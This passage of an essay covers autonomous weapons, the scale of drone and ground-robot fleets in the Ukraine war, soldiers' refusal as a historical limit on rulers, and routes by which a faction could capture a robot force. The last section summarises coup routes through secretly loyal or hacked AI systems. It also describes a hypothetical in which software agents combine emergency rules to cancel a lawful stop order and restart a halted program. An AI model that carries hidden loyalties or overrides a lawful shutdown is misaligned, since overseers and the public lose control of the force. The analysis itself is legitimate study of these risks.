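# Robot armies and political power: the capture of autonomous combat fleets, and war between machines

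## Autonomous combat robots and the size of today's fleets

A combat robot is an uncrewed machine that an armed force uses to fight or to support people who are fighting. The term covers small aerial drones, boats packed with explosives, and tracked carts that haul water to trenches. The Soviet Union built radio-controlled tanks in the 1930s, as The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026) recounts, but the quantity of these machines is new. Ukraine had only a handful of experimental land robots when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. It now orders them by the tens of thousands and builds aerial drones by the million. Over the same years, engineers have moved one task after another from human operators to software on the machines.

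### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", in the words of the US Department of Defense. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and also find it in documents of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, learning or anything like judgement. A weapon can meet it even if a person watches the whole time and can switch it off, as long as the weapon does not need anyone to act between activation and attack.

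A remotely controlled weapon needs a person to direct its movement and fire over a link, which may be a radio channel, a satellite connection or a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the machine. The weapon is still remotely controlled however far away the operator is. A technician in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade told Tamar Jacoby, writing in the Washington Monthly in August 2026, that one could drive his unit's explosive-laden carts from New York.

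Automatic weapons are harder to distinguish from autonomous ones. An automatic weapon, in this sense, has one fixed reaction to one simple trigger. A mine, for example, explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Nobody acts between the arming of the mine and the explosion, and Lundgren and Wood accept that landmines fall under the standard view, although a mine may not seem to select anything. They think this makes the standard view too broad as a final definition, but still useful as a base to which lawyers or engineers can add conditions.

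A definition of autonomy so strict that no existing machine meets it is of little help in describing an arms build-up. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. The broad definition is therefore more useful here, with the mine as its simplest case. A mine cannot tell a tank from a tractor, whereas the machines that might matter for political power move about, compare the things they sense, and attack only some of them.

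Some weapons are harder to classify, such as the American Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships against missiles since 1980. Its radar finds an incoming object, its computer works out from speed and course whether the object threatens the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires with no order from the crew. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon system. If the crew switches to a mode in which an officer must approve each engagement, the gun is no longer autonomous in the sense used here, because a person acts between activation and attack. The Pentagon's wording would still count it as autonomous, because the gun "can" select and engage targets. If autonomy depends on the mode of use, a change of settings may make a human-controlled fleet autonomous.

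A drone that finishes its attack after losing its link is a guided weapon if the pilot chose the target and an autonomous weapon system if the software did. For example, a pilot may mark a truck on the screen, and the software then holds the drone on course for it after jamming cuts the picture. The drone completes the attack alone, but it is still a guided weapon. It becomes an autonomous weapon system if the truck disappears behind a barn and the software finds another vehicle and directs the drone at that, although the hardware may be identical.

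It is very hard to tell from outside whether a person or AI chose a drone's target. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone, apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of reporting by *The New York Times*. They may well be right, but they work for one side in the war, and a crashed drone's flight path does not prove who or what chose its destination.

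In the last case, a commander orders a swarm to destroy any artillery inside a given rectangle, specifying only an area and a target type. The attack is autonomous, even though the commander has arguably selected the targets by kind and place, because the commander does not know which guns are there, or whether there are any, and the software decides which objects count as guns. If it mistakes a tractor for a howitzer, that error occurs after the last human act.

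If a drone developer's account is accurate, drones have already found and attacked targets without contact with an operator. Syzov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, cites a *New Scientist* report in which the developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, describes an experiment near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. He says the drones lost contact with their operator when they entered a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them. The developers say that destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers lay in the area afterwards. Ukraine's forces have not adopted the method widely.

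### Swarms and drones en masse

Whether those drones formed a swarm depends on how they coordinated. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force, defines a drone swarm as several uncrewed platforms that pursue a shared objective and change their behaviour, without human direction, based on communication with one another. If one drone in a swarm is lost, the others can close the gap. Drones en masse are many drones used at once without that mutual adjustment, and people coordinate them either live or through a preset plan.

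By this test, much of what news reports call a swarm is not one. Kallenborn illustrates swarm behaviour with the thousand-odd drones that drew the Olympic rings in the sky in 2018, but if each drone was following its own pre-planned path, the display was drones en masse by his definition. His other example fits better, because the 103 unarmed microdrones that the Pentagon tested in January 2017 made decisions collectively. A shared network does not make a group of machines a swarm either. In a mesh network, drones and ground robots relay an operator's commands through one another, which helps against jamming, but people still determine what each machine does.

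An enemy can break up a swarm by disrupting communication between its members or by exploiting a weakness in its control software. Neither method works against drones en masse, whose weak point is the link to the operator. Drones en masse are also much easier to assemble, since anyone can buy commercial drones and launch them together, while getting them to coordinate is a serious engineering problem. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon system, because its members may coordinate their positions in the air while a person picks every target.

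Large numbers make that last arrangement difficult to keep up, most obviously because an operator's attention is limited. Suppose each drone needs five seconds of a person's attention every minute. One operator can then serve at most twelve drones, and fewer if two need help at the same moment. An operator running a thousand could give each one only 0.06 seconds a minute. Kallenborn therefore expects that a truly massive swarm would probably need both autonomous movement and autonomous targeting. This limit applies to each operator, so an army with enough operators could still keep people in charge of thousands of drones. A later section calculates how many staff that would take.

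Jamming is another reason to make combat robots autonomous, but as long as crews can repair their links, it is as much a reason to improve communications. A remotely controlled machine that loses its link can stop, turn back or carry on, and carrying on requires software that can do the operator's work. In February 2026, a block on unregistered Starlink satellite terminals in Ukraine forced most Russian units back to radio, which has a shorter range and dead spots in low ground. They responded mostly by repairing the link. The Insider describes Russian crews setting up signal repeaters, flying escort drones and laying fibre-optic cable.

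Human control is harder to keep when there is little time to react. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar at 15 kilometres arrives in 50 seconds. If a hundred drones arrive within a minute, one gunner has 0.6 seconds for each. Better radio links don't add any time, so defence against incoming weapons became autonomous first, and interceptor drones, built to destroy other drones in flight, are becoming autonomous too.

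### Ground robots: orders, deliveries and missions

Ukraine has the largest documented programme of uncrewed ground vehicles, the land robots that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines or fire weapons. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 of them during the year, according to an article by David Kirichenko republished in the Milwaukee Independent. Ihor Shmyryov, head of the ground-robot department at the state defence-innovation platform Brave1, said the government would contract 25,000 in the first half. Orders have run somewhat behind that, with a little over 22,000 robots ordered after seven months, according to *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026).

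Shmyryov described 25,000 as twice the number of robots contracted in all of 2025, which implies that about 12,500 were contracted that year. The trade site Robot Today gives a figure of more than 15,000 delivered to the front in the same year, which it attributes to the Defence Ministry. Deliveries probably exceeded central contracts because some robots came from earlier contracts or were bought by brigades, whose purchases Shmyryov counts on top of the state's total, but this has not been established.

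Neither number shows how many working robots Ukraine has on a given day. The Insider reported that logistics robots near Pokrovsk lasted two sorties on average. At that loss rate, 15,000 deliveries in a year could mean a standing fleet of a few thousand or fewer.

Mission counts are a better guide to how much the robots are used. Ukrainian ground robots completed about 22,000 missions in the first quarter of 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports Defence Ministry figures of 8 December, which show that supply and evacuation missions rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November and totalled 203,019 over the eleven months. Units earn points towards new equipment for each mission they document, so some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping. But Brave1 staff verify the entries, and the number of units with ground robots also rose, from 117 in January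 to 230 in May, according to War on the Rocks.

Ground robots are used mainly for supply and evacuation. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that these make up roughly 19 in 20 tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, while combat makes up 2 percent. An officer in the army's uncrewed-systems command gave The Insider different figures for ground-robot missions as a whole: 47 percent logistics and evacuation, about 25 percent engineering work such as minelaying, and the rest combat and "special objectives". The two sources may classify tasks differently, or the brigade may not be typical. Either way, the 50,000 vehicles are not all armed. The unarmed ones may not stay harmless, however, since manufacturers already sell the same chassis in armed and unarmed versions. Russia's most common model, the Kuryer, comes as a carrier or with a machine gun or grenade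 launcher.

Russia's fleet is harder to estimate. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the entire war, which was 3,213 on 23 November. The two figures cannot both be counts of destroyed machines, since the one for 2026 alone is higher. Crews may recover a robot after a hit, or two units may claim the same one. Analysts who accept only losses visible in photographs and video had confirmed the loss of 71 Russian ground robots and 207 Ukrainian ones by 1 April. Russia probably has thousands of ground robots, but probably fewer than Ukraine.

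The United States buys few ground robots because each one is so expensive. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* puts American commitments for fiscal 2026 at just over $115 million. The Insider calculates that the 15 million hryvnias (about $340,000) Ukraine pays to the family of a dead soldier would buy and deploy around 35 robots, at close to $10,000 each. A similar comparison for Russia gives nearly $14,000 for a Kuryer chassis. The US Marine Corps and the Army's Rangers are paying almost $25 million for "more than a dozen" vehicles from Overland AI, which could be as much as $1.9 million apiece if the money covers nothing else. At $10,000 each, Ukraine's order of 50,000 would cost about half a billion dollars, which most states could afford.

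### Aerial drones

Ukraine is making more than seven million aerial drones this year, up from a few thousand in 2022, according to Jacoby's figures. That is about 140 for every ground robot it plans to field. Most of these drones are small and fly only once. The cheap attack models cost around $500, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

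The available comparison for the other large producers is older and rougher. In November 2025, US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Reuters that Russia and Ukraine were each making about four million drones a year, that China could probably make more than twice as many, and that the US Army was buying about 50,000. He wanted it to buy at least a million over the following two or three years. The Chinese figure is an estimate of production capacity, not of its army's stockpile, but capacity might matter more in a long war.

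### What people still steer

Very few of these machines fight without a person involved. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that fully autonomous warfare is still an aspiration, partial autonomy has advanced mostly in the air, and people remain critical to decisions to attack.

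Ground robots rely even more on human operators. Jacoby spent a night with a crew that sent three explosive carts towards a Russian bunker about 50 kilometres away. Three operators steered the carts by joystick for more than five hours, with a navigator and a commander giving directions, until a single Russian drone set off an explosion that destroyed all three carts. Software handles fields and forests full of craters, mud and abandoned vehicles far less well than open sky. Earlier in 2026 the Lowy Institute described autonomous navigation for Ukrainian ground robots as still in development.

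Software has taken over narrower functions. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both armies have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves to the target. A Ukrainian soldier told Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the software spots a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it, and draws a square around it. Similar software on some armed ground robots helps the operator find people at longer range, and the operator then decides whether to fire.

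The newest systems have more autonomy, mainly against other machines. In June 2026 Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps unveiled a robotic air-defence system that can track and engage aerial targets on its own. Overland AI is developing vehicles that can drive and clear obstacles when cut off from communications, and American programmes generally aim for more autonomy than Ukrainian ones. Some machines can now find a target alone, some can reach it without a communications link, and some can attack it alone. But no cheap machine that does all three, and that commanders trust enough to release in large numbers, is in general service yet. McAuliffe thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years.

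Armies hold back partly by choice. The deputy commander of the unit Jacoby visited told her, "Only a man can pull the trigger." That is a rule about how to use the machines, and another commander could drop it.

A robot force is a fleet of combat robots large enough to do the work of military units. Ukraine is building something like one, though crews still run it at every stage. One question is whether a single ruler, officer, company or faction could capture such a force, meaning gain effective command of it outside lawful control, and use it to seize or keep power at home. The attempt might be a coup, in which a small group illegally seizes state power by force or the threat of it, or an executive coup, in which a leader already in office takes unchecked power. Other questions are what fighting between states' automated forces would look like, and whether building such forces would drive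 rivals to build more or to strike first.

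## Soldiers' obedience as a limit on rulers

Armies consist of people, and people can decline to do what their commanders order. Some writers on autonomous weapons think this possibility has long protected populations from their own governments, and that a robot force would end the protection. Their argument has five steps:

1. A ruler who wants to hold power by force needs many people to apply it.
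2. Those people sometimes refuse.
3. Rulers know this, and the prospect of refusal restrains them.
4. Robots do not refuse.
5. So a ruler who replaces soldiers with robots escapes a restraint.

Someone could accept this conclusion and still expect elections, courts or the need for a working economy to hold a ruler back. The conclusion also applies only to the extent that robots replace people. If a robot force needs ten thousand operators, the ruler still has to keep ten thousand people willing to obey. A later section estimates how many people such a force would need. The fourth premise describes machines as engineers now build them. A designer could in principle make a robot that rejects unlawful orders, a possibility covered in the section on domestic safeguards. The first three premises are about human beings and can be tested against plenty of historical evidence.

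### From Hume to Amodei

David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his Mamluk soldiers "like men, by their opinion". On this view, force alone cannot explain government, because somebody first has to persuade the people who apply it.

Armin Krishnan, a security scholar, applied this idea to machines in his 2009 book *Killer Robots*. Human Rights Watch brought it to a much wider audience with *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report was mainly concerned with civilians in wartime, but it also argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities, such as compassion, that restrain unlawful killing. Troops ordered to fire on their own people may turn on the dictator who gave the order, but a dictator with robots would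 not have to fear this.

Human Rights Watch still mentions domestic use, though for a different reason. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons would cope badly with complex scenes such as protests because they miss subtle clues to people's intentions. This objection is about incompetence, but a machine that read those intentions perfectly would be no less dangerous to protesters if its owner wanted them dead.

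In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that states could use lethal robots to suppress domestic enemies, terrorise the population and break up demonstrations. He added, citing Krishnan, that robots are said not to question their commanders or stage coups.

Soldiers who can refuse a ruler can also remove him. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. A dictator therefore has more reason to fear his own officers than popular revolt, and a robot force that reliably obeyed him would protect him from both.

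The most widely read version of this argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published in January 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the central passage, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that autocrats need people to carry out repression, that there is often a limit to what those people will do, and that AI would remove this limit. He lists four uses of AI that tend to favour autocracy: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic decision-making. He would forbid democracies to use mass surveillance or mass propaganda on their own citizens, but he finds it harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons because they can also be used legitimately to defend democracies.

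Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, fears that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He raised this again in a CBS interview in February 2026, when Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. In The Singju Post's transcript (2026), he imagines ten million drones under one person or a small group and says the country needs to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". He does not rule out building such a fleet, since adversaries may build one too.

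Human Rights Watch and Heyns compare a robot with a soldier, while Amodei counts the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. This number matters even if each person is very obedient. Suppose an order can be carried out only if every participant complies, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is about 95 percent with five participants (0.99 to the fifth power) and about 0.004 percent with a thousand.

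Commanders can replace a soldier who refuses an order, and can usually manage without him. Soldiers also watch one another when deciding whether to obey, so a large force may obey completely or collapse within hours. Evidence on defection has to be read with this in mind.

### Defection and the success of protest movements

Repression takes a great deal of labour. East Germany's Ministry for State Security had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, not counting informers, police and soldiers. It is harder to establish how often people in such jobs stop cooperating and what happens when they do.

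The best-known attempt is *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, which they expanded into a book in 2011. They studied 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They defined a campaign as a lasting, organised series of events aimed at a particular target, such as a movement to bring down a government, so a single riot does not count. They judged success by comparing each campaign's stated goals with its results. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

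Defection is a large part of their explanation. They use the word for any withdrawal of support from the government, so a police officer who stops obeying orders has defected even if he never joins the protesters. They give two reasons why defection is more likely when the opposition is unarmed. First, shooting unarmed people has political and personal repercussions that shooting insurgents does not. Second, a soldier who tries to join an armed group risks being killed by it, or punished by his own side if he fails to get away, while a crowd that has renounced violence poses no such threat to him.

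According to the E-International Relations review of the book, defections by the security forces raise a campaign's probability of success by 60 percent. That could mean a proportional rise, which would take a 30 percent chance of success to 48 percent, or a rise of 60 percentage points, which would take it to 90 percent. The association is substantial either way. The size of the campaign matters too, since 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns obtained defections, according to Levine's summary of the book.

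These figures support the view that soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and they show that governments fall more often when soldiers do. They are weaker evidence that refusal causes the fall. Soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing, which must explain part of the association. The data also leave out campaigns that never started, and people may not start one where everyone knows that the troops will shoot. The share of all rulers who have had reason to fear refusal may therefore be much smaller than the figures suggest.

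Time also seems to favour the government. Williamson (2018), in *A long walk to freedom*, reanalysed 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006 and found that nonviolent movements have an advantage over armed ones only in their first several years. After that, the crowds shrink and defections become less likely. Because movements may choose nonviolence where they already expect to win, he used countries' fertility rates as a stand-in for the choice of method. This approach works only if fertility does not affect success in some other way. His result fits the idea that soldiers consider a movement's momentum when deciding whether to defect, so a ruler who keeps his forces together early on has probably survived the most dangerous period.

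Protesters have also succeeded less often since the period these studies cover. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, although violent ones did worse, at about 8 percent. The decline happened without robots, and Chenoweth attributes it partly to smaller movements and partly to governments that have learned how to handle them.

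### Why officers watch one another

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why refusal is so uneven. Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's many coups and combined their accounts with data on coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He thinks that once an attempt has begun, most officers care more about avoiding a fight within the army and not ending up on the losing side than about which side's cause they prefer. He rejects the common views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or something like an election among officers.

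Game theorists call such a situation a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. Suppose two regimental commanders learn at dawn that a general has declared himself president. The coup succeeds if both accept him and fails if both stay with the government, in either case without bloodshed. The worst result for each commander is that they choose differently, because their regiments may then have to fight. Each therefore tries to guess what the other will do, and his own opinion of the general may have little effect on his choice.

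Coup plotters try to seize the radio station so that they can confidently announce to every officer that the matter is settled. Each officer who hears the broadcast also knows that the others have heard it. Singh calls this "making a fact". Senior commanders are best placed to do it because they can summon meetings and send orders down the normal chain of command. Their coup attempts succeed much more often than those of junior ranks.

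The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is one of Singh's cases. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. On 19 August they announced a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow, but they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. That evening the main television news showed Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and the plotters' nominal leader at a press conference, his hands shaking. The plotters expected officers, including some from the KGB's Alpha unit, to storm the Russian parliament building, but the officers objected or stalled. Three civilians died in the streets before the defence minister ordered the troops out on 21 August.

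Some of those officers later said they had refused because an assault would have meant a massacre. Singh puts more weight on the plotters' failure to look like winners. Both can be true, since an officer with moral doubts will find it much easier to act on them when he thinks others are hesitating too. But if Singh is broadly right, refusal depends less on soldiers' decency than on what officers believe about one another, and a ruler who controls those beliefs can get obedience from people who dislike him.

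Robots form no beliefs about who is winning a coup, so they would not waver. And if the remaining human officers were sure that the robots would obey the plotters, that certainty could convince them that the coup would succeed, as the radio broadcast can.

### Leipzig and Beijing, Tunis and Damascus

In 1989 two communist governments faced huge peaceful crowds within months of each other. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the East German state had gathered around 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen. Some militia members had failed to report for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the city's acting party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and pulled his forces back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

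No unit in Leipzig rejected a direct order to fire, although people often describe it as the night the troops refused to shoot. Officials had an outnumbered and partly unreliable force, and they chose not to risk giving the order. They also knew that Soviet troops stationed in the country would not intervene to help them. Leipzig is therefore rather good evidence for the third premise, that the prospect of refusal restrains rulers, but less good evidence for refusal itself.

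A general's refusal to obey did not save the protesters in Beijing in 1989. After the Chinese government declared martial law on 20 May, crowds blocked the army's columns and the soldiers withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The leadership replaced him, waited, and brought in units from many parts of the country, perhaps 200,000 men altogether. On the night of 3 June, these troops, including the 38th Group Army under its new commander, shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead run from several hundred to several thousand.

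Xu's refusal may have helped delay the assault by about two weeks. It did not spread, because the party could remove one general, surround the doubtful units with others and make clear to every officer which side would win. The leaders were probably not certain that their soldiers would obey, since they used more armies than they would otherwise have needed to clear one city of unarmed people.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 offer a second pair. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia had ruled for 23 years with a large police force and a small army that he kept underfunded and out of politics. The police shot and killed scores of people, but the army did not fight for him, and he fled on 14 January. According to a famous story, the army's chief, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire on the crowds. There is little evidence that Ben Ali gave the order, and a blogger who spread the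 story later said he had made it up. The army still defected by Stephan and Chenoweth's definition, since it withdrew its support, but Tunisia is a poor example of soldiers refusing an order to kill.

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, belonged to the Alawite minority, around a tenth of the population, and Alawites held most of the important commands in his army. When protests began in March 2011, his troops fired on them. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted over the following years, most of them Sunni conscripts, but they usually left alone or in small groups rather than as whole units. Assad kept units whose loyalty he doubted in barracks and relied on trusted ones, such as the Fourth Armoured Division, in which his brother Maher held command. Iran, Hezbollah and later Russia made up for the missing manpower. Assad stayed in power for more than thirteen years after the protests began.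 In late November 2024 rebels began an offensive in the north, the army stopped fighting, and the government fell in less than two weeks.

These five crises suggest that the composition of a force matters more than how much brutality its ruler is ready to order. However, they are famous partly because they ended so dramatically, so they are not a representative sample.

### Conscription and the vote

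If rulers need soldiers, people might be able to bargain for political rights in return for serving. Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population bears arms. Swedish suffrage campaigners made the bargain explicit with the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave nearly all men the vote by the end of that decade. Britain extended the vote to almost all adult men, and to many women, in 1918, when millions of men were in uniform.

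Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways made armies of millions possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could carry and supply so many soldiers. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. If rights came with mass armies, those rights might weaken as machines take over more of the fighting. Zvi argues more broadly that AI will remove democracy's foundations once neither the economy nor military power depends on large numbers of people.

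The historical link between conscription and voting rights is loose. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, but from 1849 until 1918 it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a study of the history of voting rights, found that elites let poorer men vote mainly under the threat of revolution. Soldiers still matter in this explanation, because a revolution is a serious threat only if the army might not put it down, but the explanation does not require a mass army. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Germany suspended it in 2011, and neither took the vote away from anyone. Voting rights evidently survive the end of conscription, even though conscription may have helped produce them, at least while armies still recruit from the population and the economy still needs workers.

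### What rulers manage without robots

Rulers have put great effort into making soldiers less likely to refuse orders, which is evidence that they fear refusal. James Quinlivan called their methods "coup-proofing" in a 1999 article on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. A ruler fills key posts with relatives or members of his own sect. He builds a second army to watch the first, as the Saudi monarchy did with its National Guard and Saddam Hussein with the Republican Guard. He also sets up several security agencies that report on the armed forces and on one another.

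Rulers can make disobedience even less likely by recruiting outsiders. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy governs a mostly Shia population, keeps most Shia out of the security forces and has hired many Sunnis from Pakistan and other Arab countries. During the mass protests of 2011, these forces cleared the main protest camp after Saudi and Emirati units had arrived in support, and hardly any of their members defected. Soldiers' willingness to disobey, the restraint that robots are supposed to remove, already gave the protesters little protection.

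Such arrangements carry risks. Erica De Bruin finds in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coups fail more often where a ruler has built rival forces, but that creating a new force can provoke a coup attempt by officers who resent it. Officers chosen for loyalty may also be bad at fighting foreign enemies. And a guard strong enough to protect a ruler can also depose him. In July 2023 the head of Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president, and the head of Gabon's Republican Guard did the same a month later.

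A robot force would appeal to a ruler because it might spare him these drawbacks. He would not need to promote relatives to control it, it would have no ambitions of its own, and he would not have to make it less effective in war to protect himself from it. It would also work for rulers who cannot build an army like Syria's or Bahrain's. An elected president with a national, professional force has no loyal sect to recruit from and could not replace half the officer corps with relatives unnoticed, but buying machines for national defence is ordinary government business.

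### Machines and unordered atrocities

Some soldiers refuse orders to kill, and others kill without orders. Defenders of autonomous weapons emphasise the second problem, and Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council presents their case fairly. Robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and they do not rape. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may fire to save himself, while a robot can move closer and wait until someone shoots at it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would make a weapon follow the laws of war. Robots can also record what they did, which soldiers often do not.

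This reply is consistent with the first three premises, and most of it relies on the fourth, since machines would commit fewer unauthorised atrocities because they do what their programmers and commanders intend. It challenges an inference people tend to draw from the fifth step, that a population is worse off once its ruler has escaped the restraint. If most killings of civilians come from panic and indiscipline, obedient machines might prevent more deaths than they cause.

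This reply is stronger when soldiers start the violence themselves than when their rulers order it. In May 1970 National Guardsmen shot dead four students at Kent State University in Ohio, and no one has established that an officer ordered them to fire. Machines programmed to hold fire until attacked might well have prevented those deaths. In Beijing and Syria the rulers chose to use violence, and better discipline would have made things worse. Heyns says that robots would not inflict deliberate suffering "unless specifically programmed to do so", and a ruler who wants to terrorise a city is the person most likely to have them programmed that way. An ethical governor that rejected such orders would make the fourth premise false, but only while the ruler could not switch it off.

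Heyns also objects that, although soldiers are capable of depravity, some behave better than the rules require. When American soldiers murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of survivors and got the survivors out. A machine built to meet the minimum standard would not have joined in the murders unless someone had set it to, but it would not have rescued the survivors either.

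### Whom the restraint has protected

Soldiers' refusal to obey has limited rulers, but not reliably. It has worked best when a movement was large and unarmed, its members came from the same towns and families as the troops, and it was in its early months, when officers were unsure of one another. Leipzig met most of these conditions and Bahrain almost none. The Beijing case suggests that a determined leadership can overcome refusal if it has enough other units and the time to bring them in.

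Soldiers' willingness to disobey has given much less protection to people the soldiers regard as foreign. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a movement may have less leverage when it differs from its opponents in religion, language or culture. When Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country in 2017, its soldiers showed no sign of large-scale refusal. Replacing soldiers with robots would remove little protection from a minority in that position.

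Citizens of established democracies probably have the most to lose if machines replace soldiers. Their armed forces draw on the whole population and swear loyalty to a constitution, and many people in them could obstruct an order to fire on peaceful crowds or shut down a parliament. It is uncertain how many would, because leaders in these countries rarely give such orders. Leaders may hold back partly because they fear soldiers would disobey, or courts and elections may stop most of them long before they could give the order.

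## How one person or faction could take control of a robot force

Robots can free a ruler from his soldiers' doubts only if they obey him, so anyone planning to use a robot force for a coup must first gain control of it. The most detailed account of how this might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The report describes four routes. A leader could have the robots built to rank his orders above the law. A developer could secretly program them to be loyal to a particular person or group. An attacker could hack them. Someone could also secretly build a private force, even in a country whose army had no robots.

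Davidson and his co-authors were writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They described such AI as much more advanced than what existed in April 2025, when they wrote. Some of the routes to control of a robot force depend heavily on it, while others hardly need it.

### Robots that rank one person above the law

An AI system has a singular loyalty if its makers openly build it to obey one person or small group above the law. A head of state is in the best position to ask for this. In many countries the head of state already formally commands the armed forces, so demanding that military robots obey him sounds like normal military practice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state,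 but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

Engineers design today's military AI to follow instructions and leave human operators to judge whether an order is legal. If an army removes the operators, it also removes this legal check, unless someone builds a replacement. In an August 2025 podcast interview (AXRP episode 46, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), Davidson said he thinks robots that obey only the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, which divides control of the military. But the text was written without robot armies in mind, and he is not confident that it forbids such robots.

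This route requires a large force of robots that can work without human crews, but not secrecy or superhuman AI. Its main weakness is its openness, because legislators, judges, officers and engineers can see the command structure before the robots arrive and refuse to fund or build it. The leader therefore has to win a public argument while he still depends on people. Davidson replies that a leader who acts openly cannot be caught, because he claims a right to everything he does, and that a war scare may silence his critics. Openness seems a fairly strong obstacle where a legislature controls military spending and is willing to use that power, but it is a weak one in countries such as China and Russia, where, as Davidson says, the executive starts from a very strong position.

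A command structure can also fail even when each part looks reasonable. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a hypothetical military computing system run by five software agents, which handle planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and continuity of service. The government has lawfully ordered the system to stop running a high-risk autonomous program. No agent can restart the program alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can. In one of them, the planning agent classifies the program as critical. The cyber-defence agent then flags the civilian who ordered the stop as missing from the command roster, which cancels the order. The continuity agent then restarts the program.

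Four emergency rules make this possible, each with a sensible purpose and each approved by a different office. None is dangerous alone, but two of the six possible pairs are. An official who wanted a force that nobody could stop might therefore need only two harmless-looking exceptions, from two offices that never discussed them with each other. Sahoo and Shenk analysed the system by hand and ran no experiment, so their result does not show how common such gaps are in real systems.

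### When courts disagree about an order

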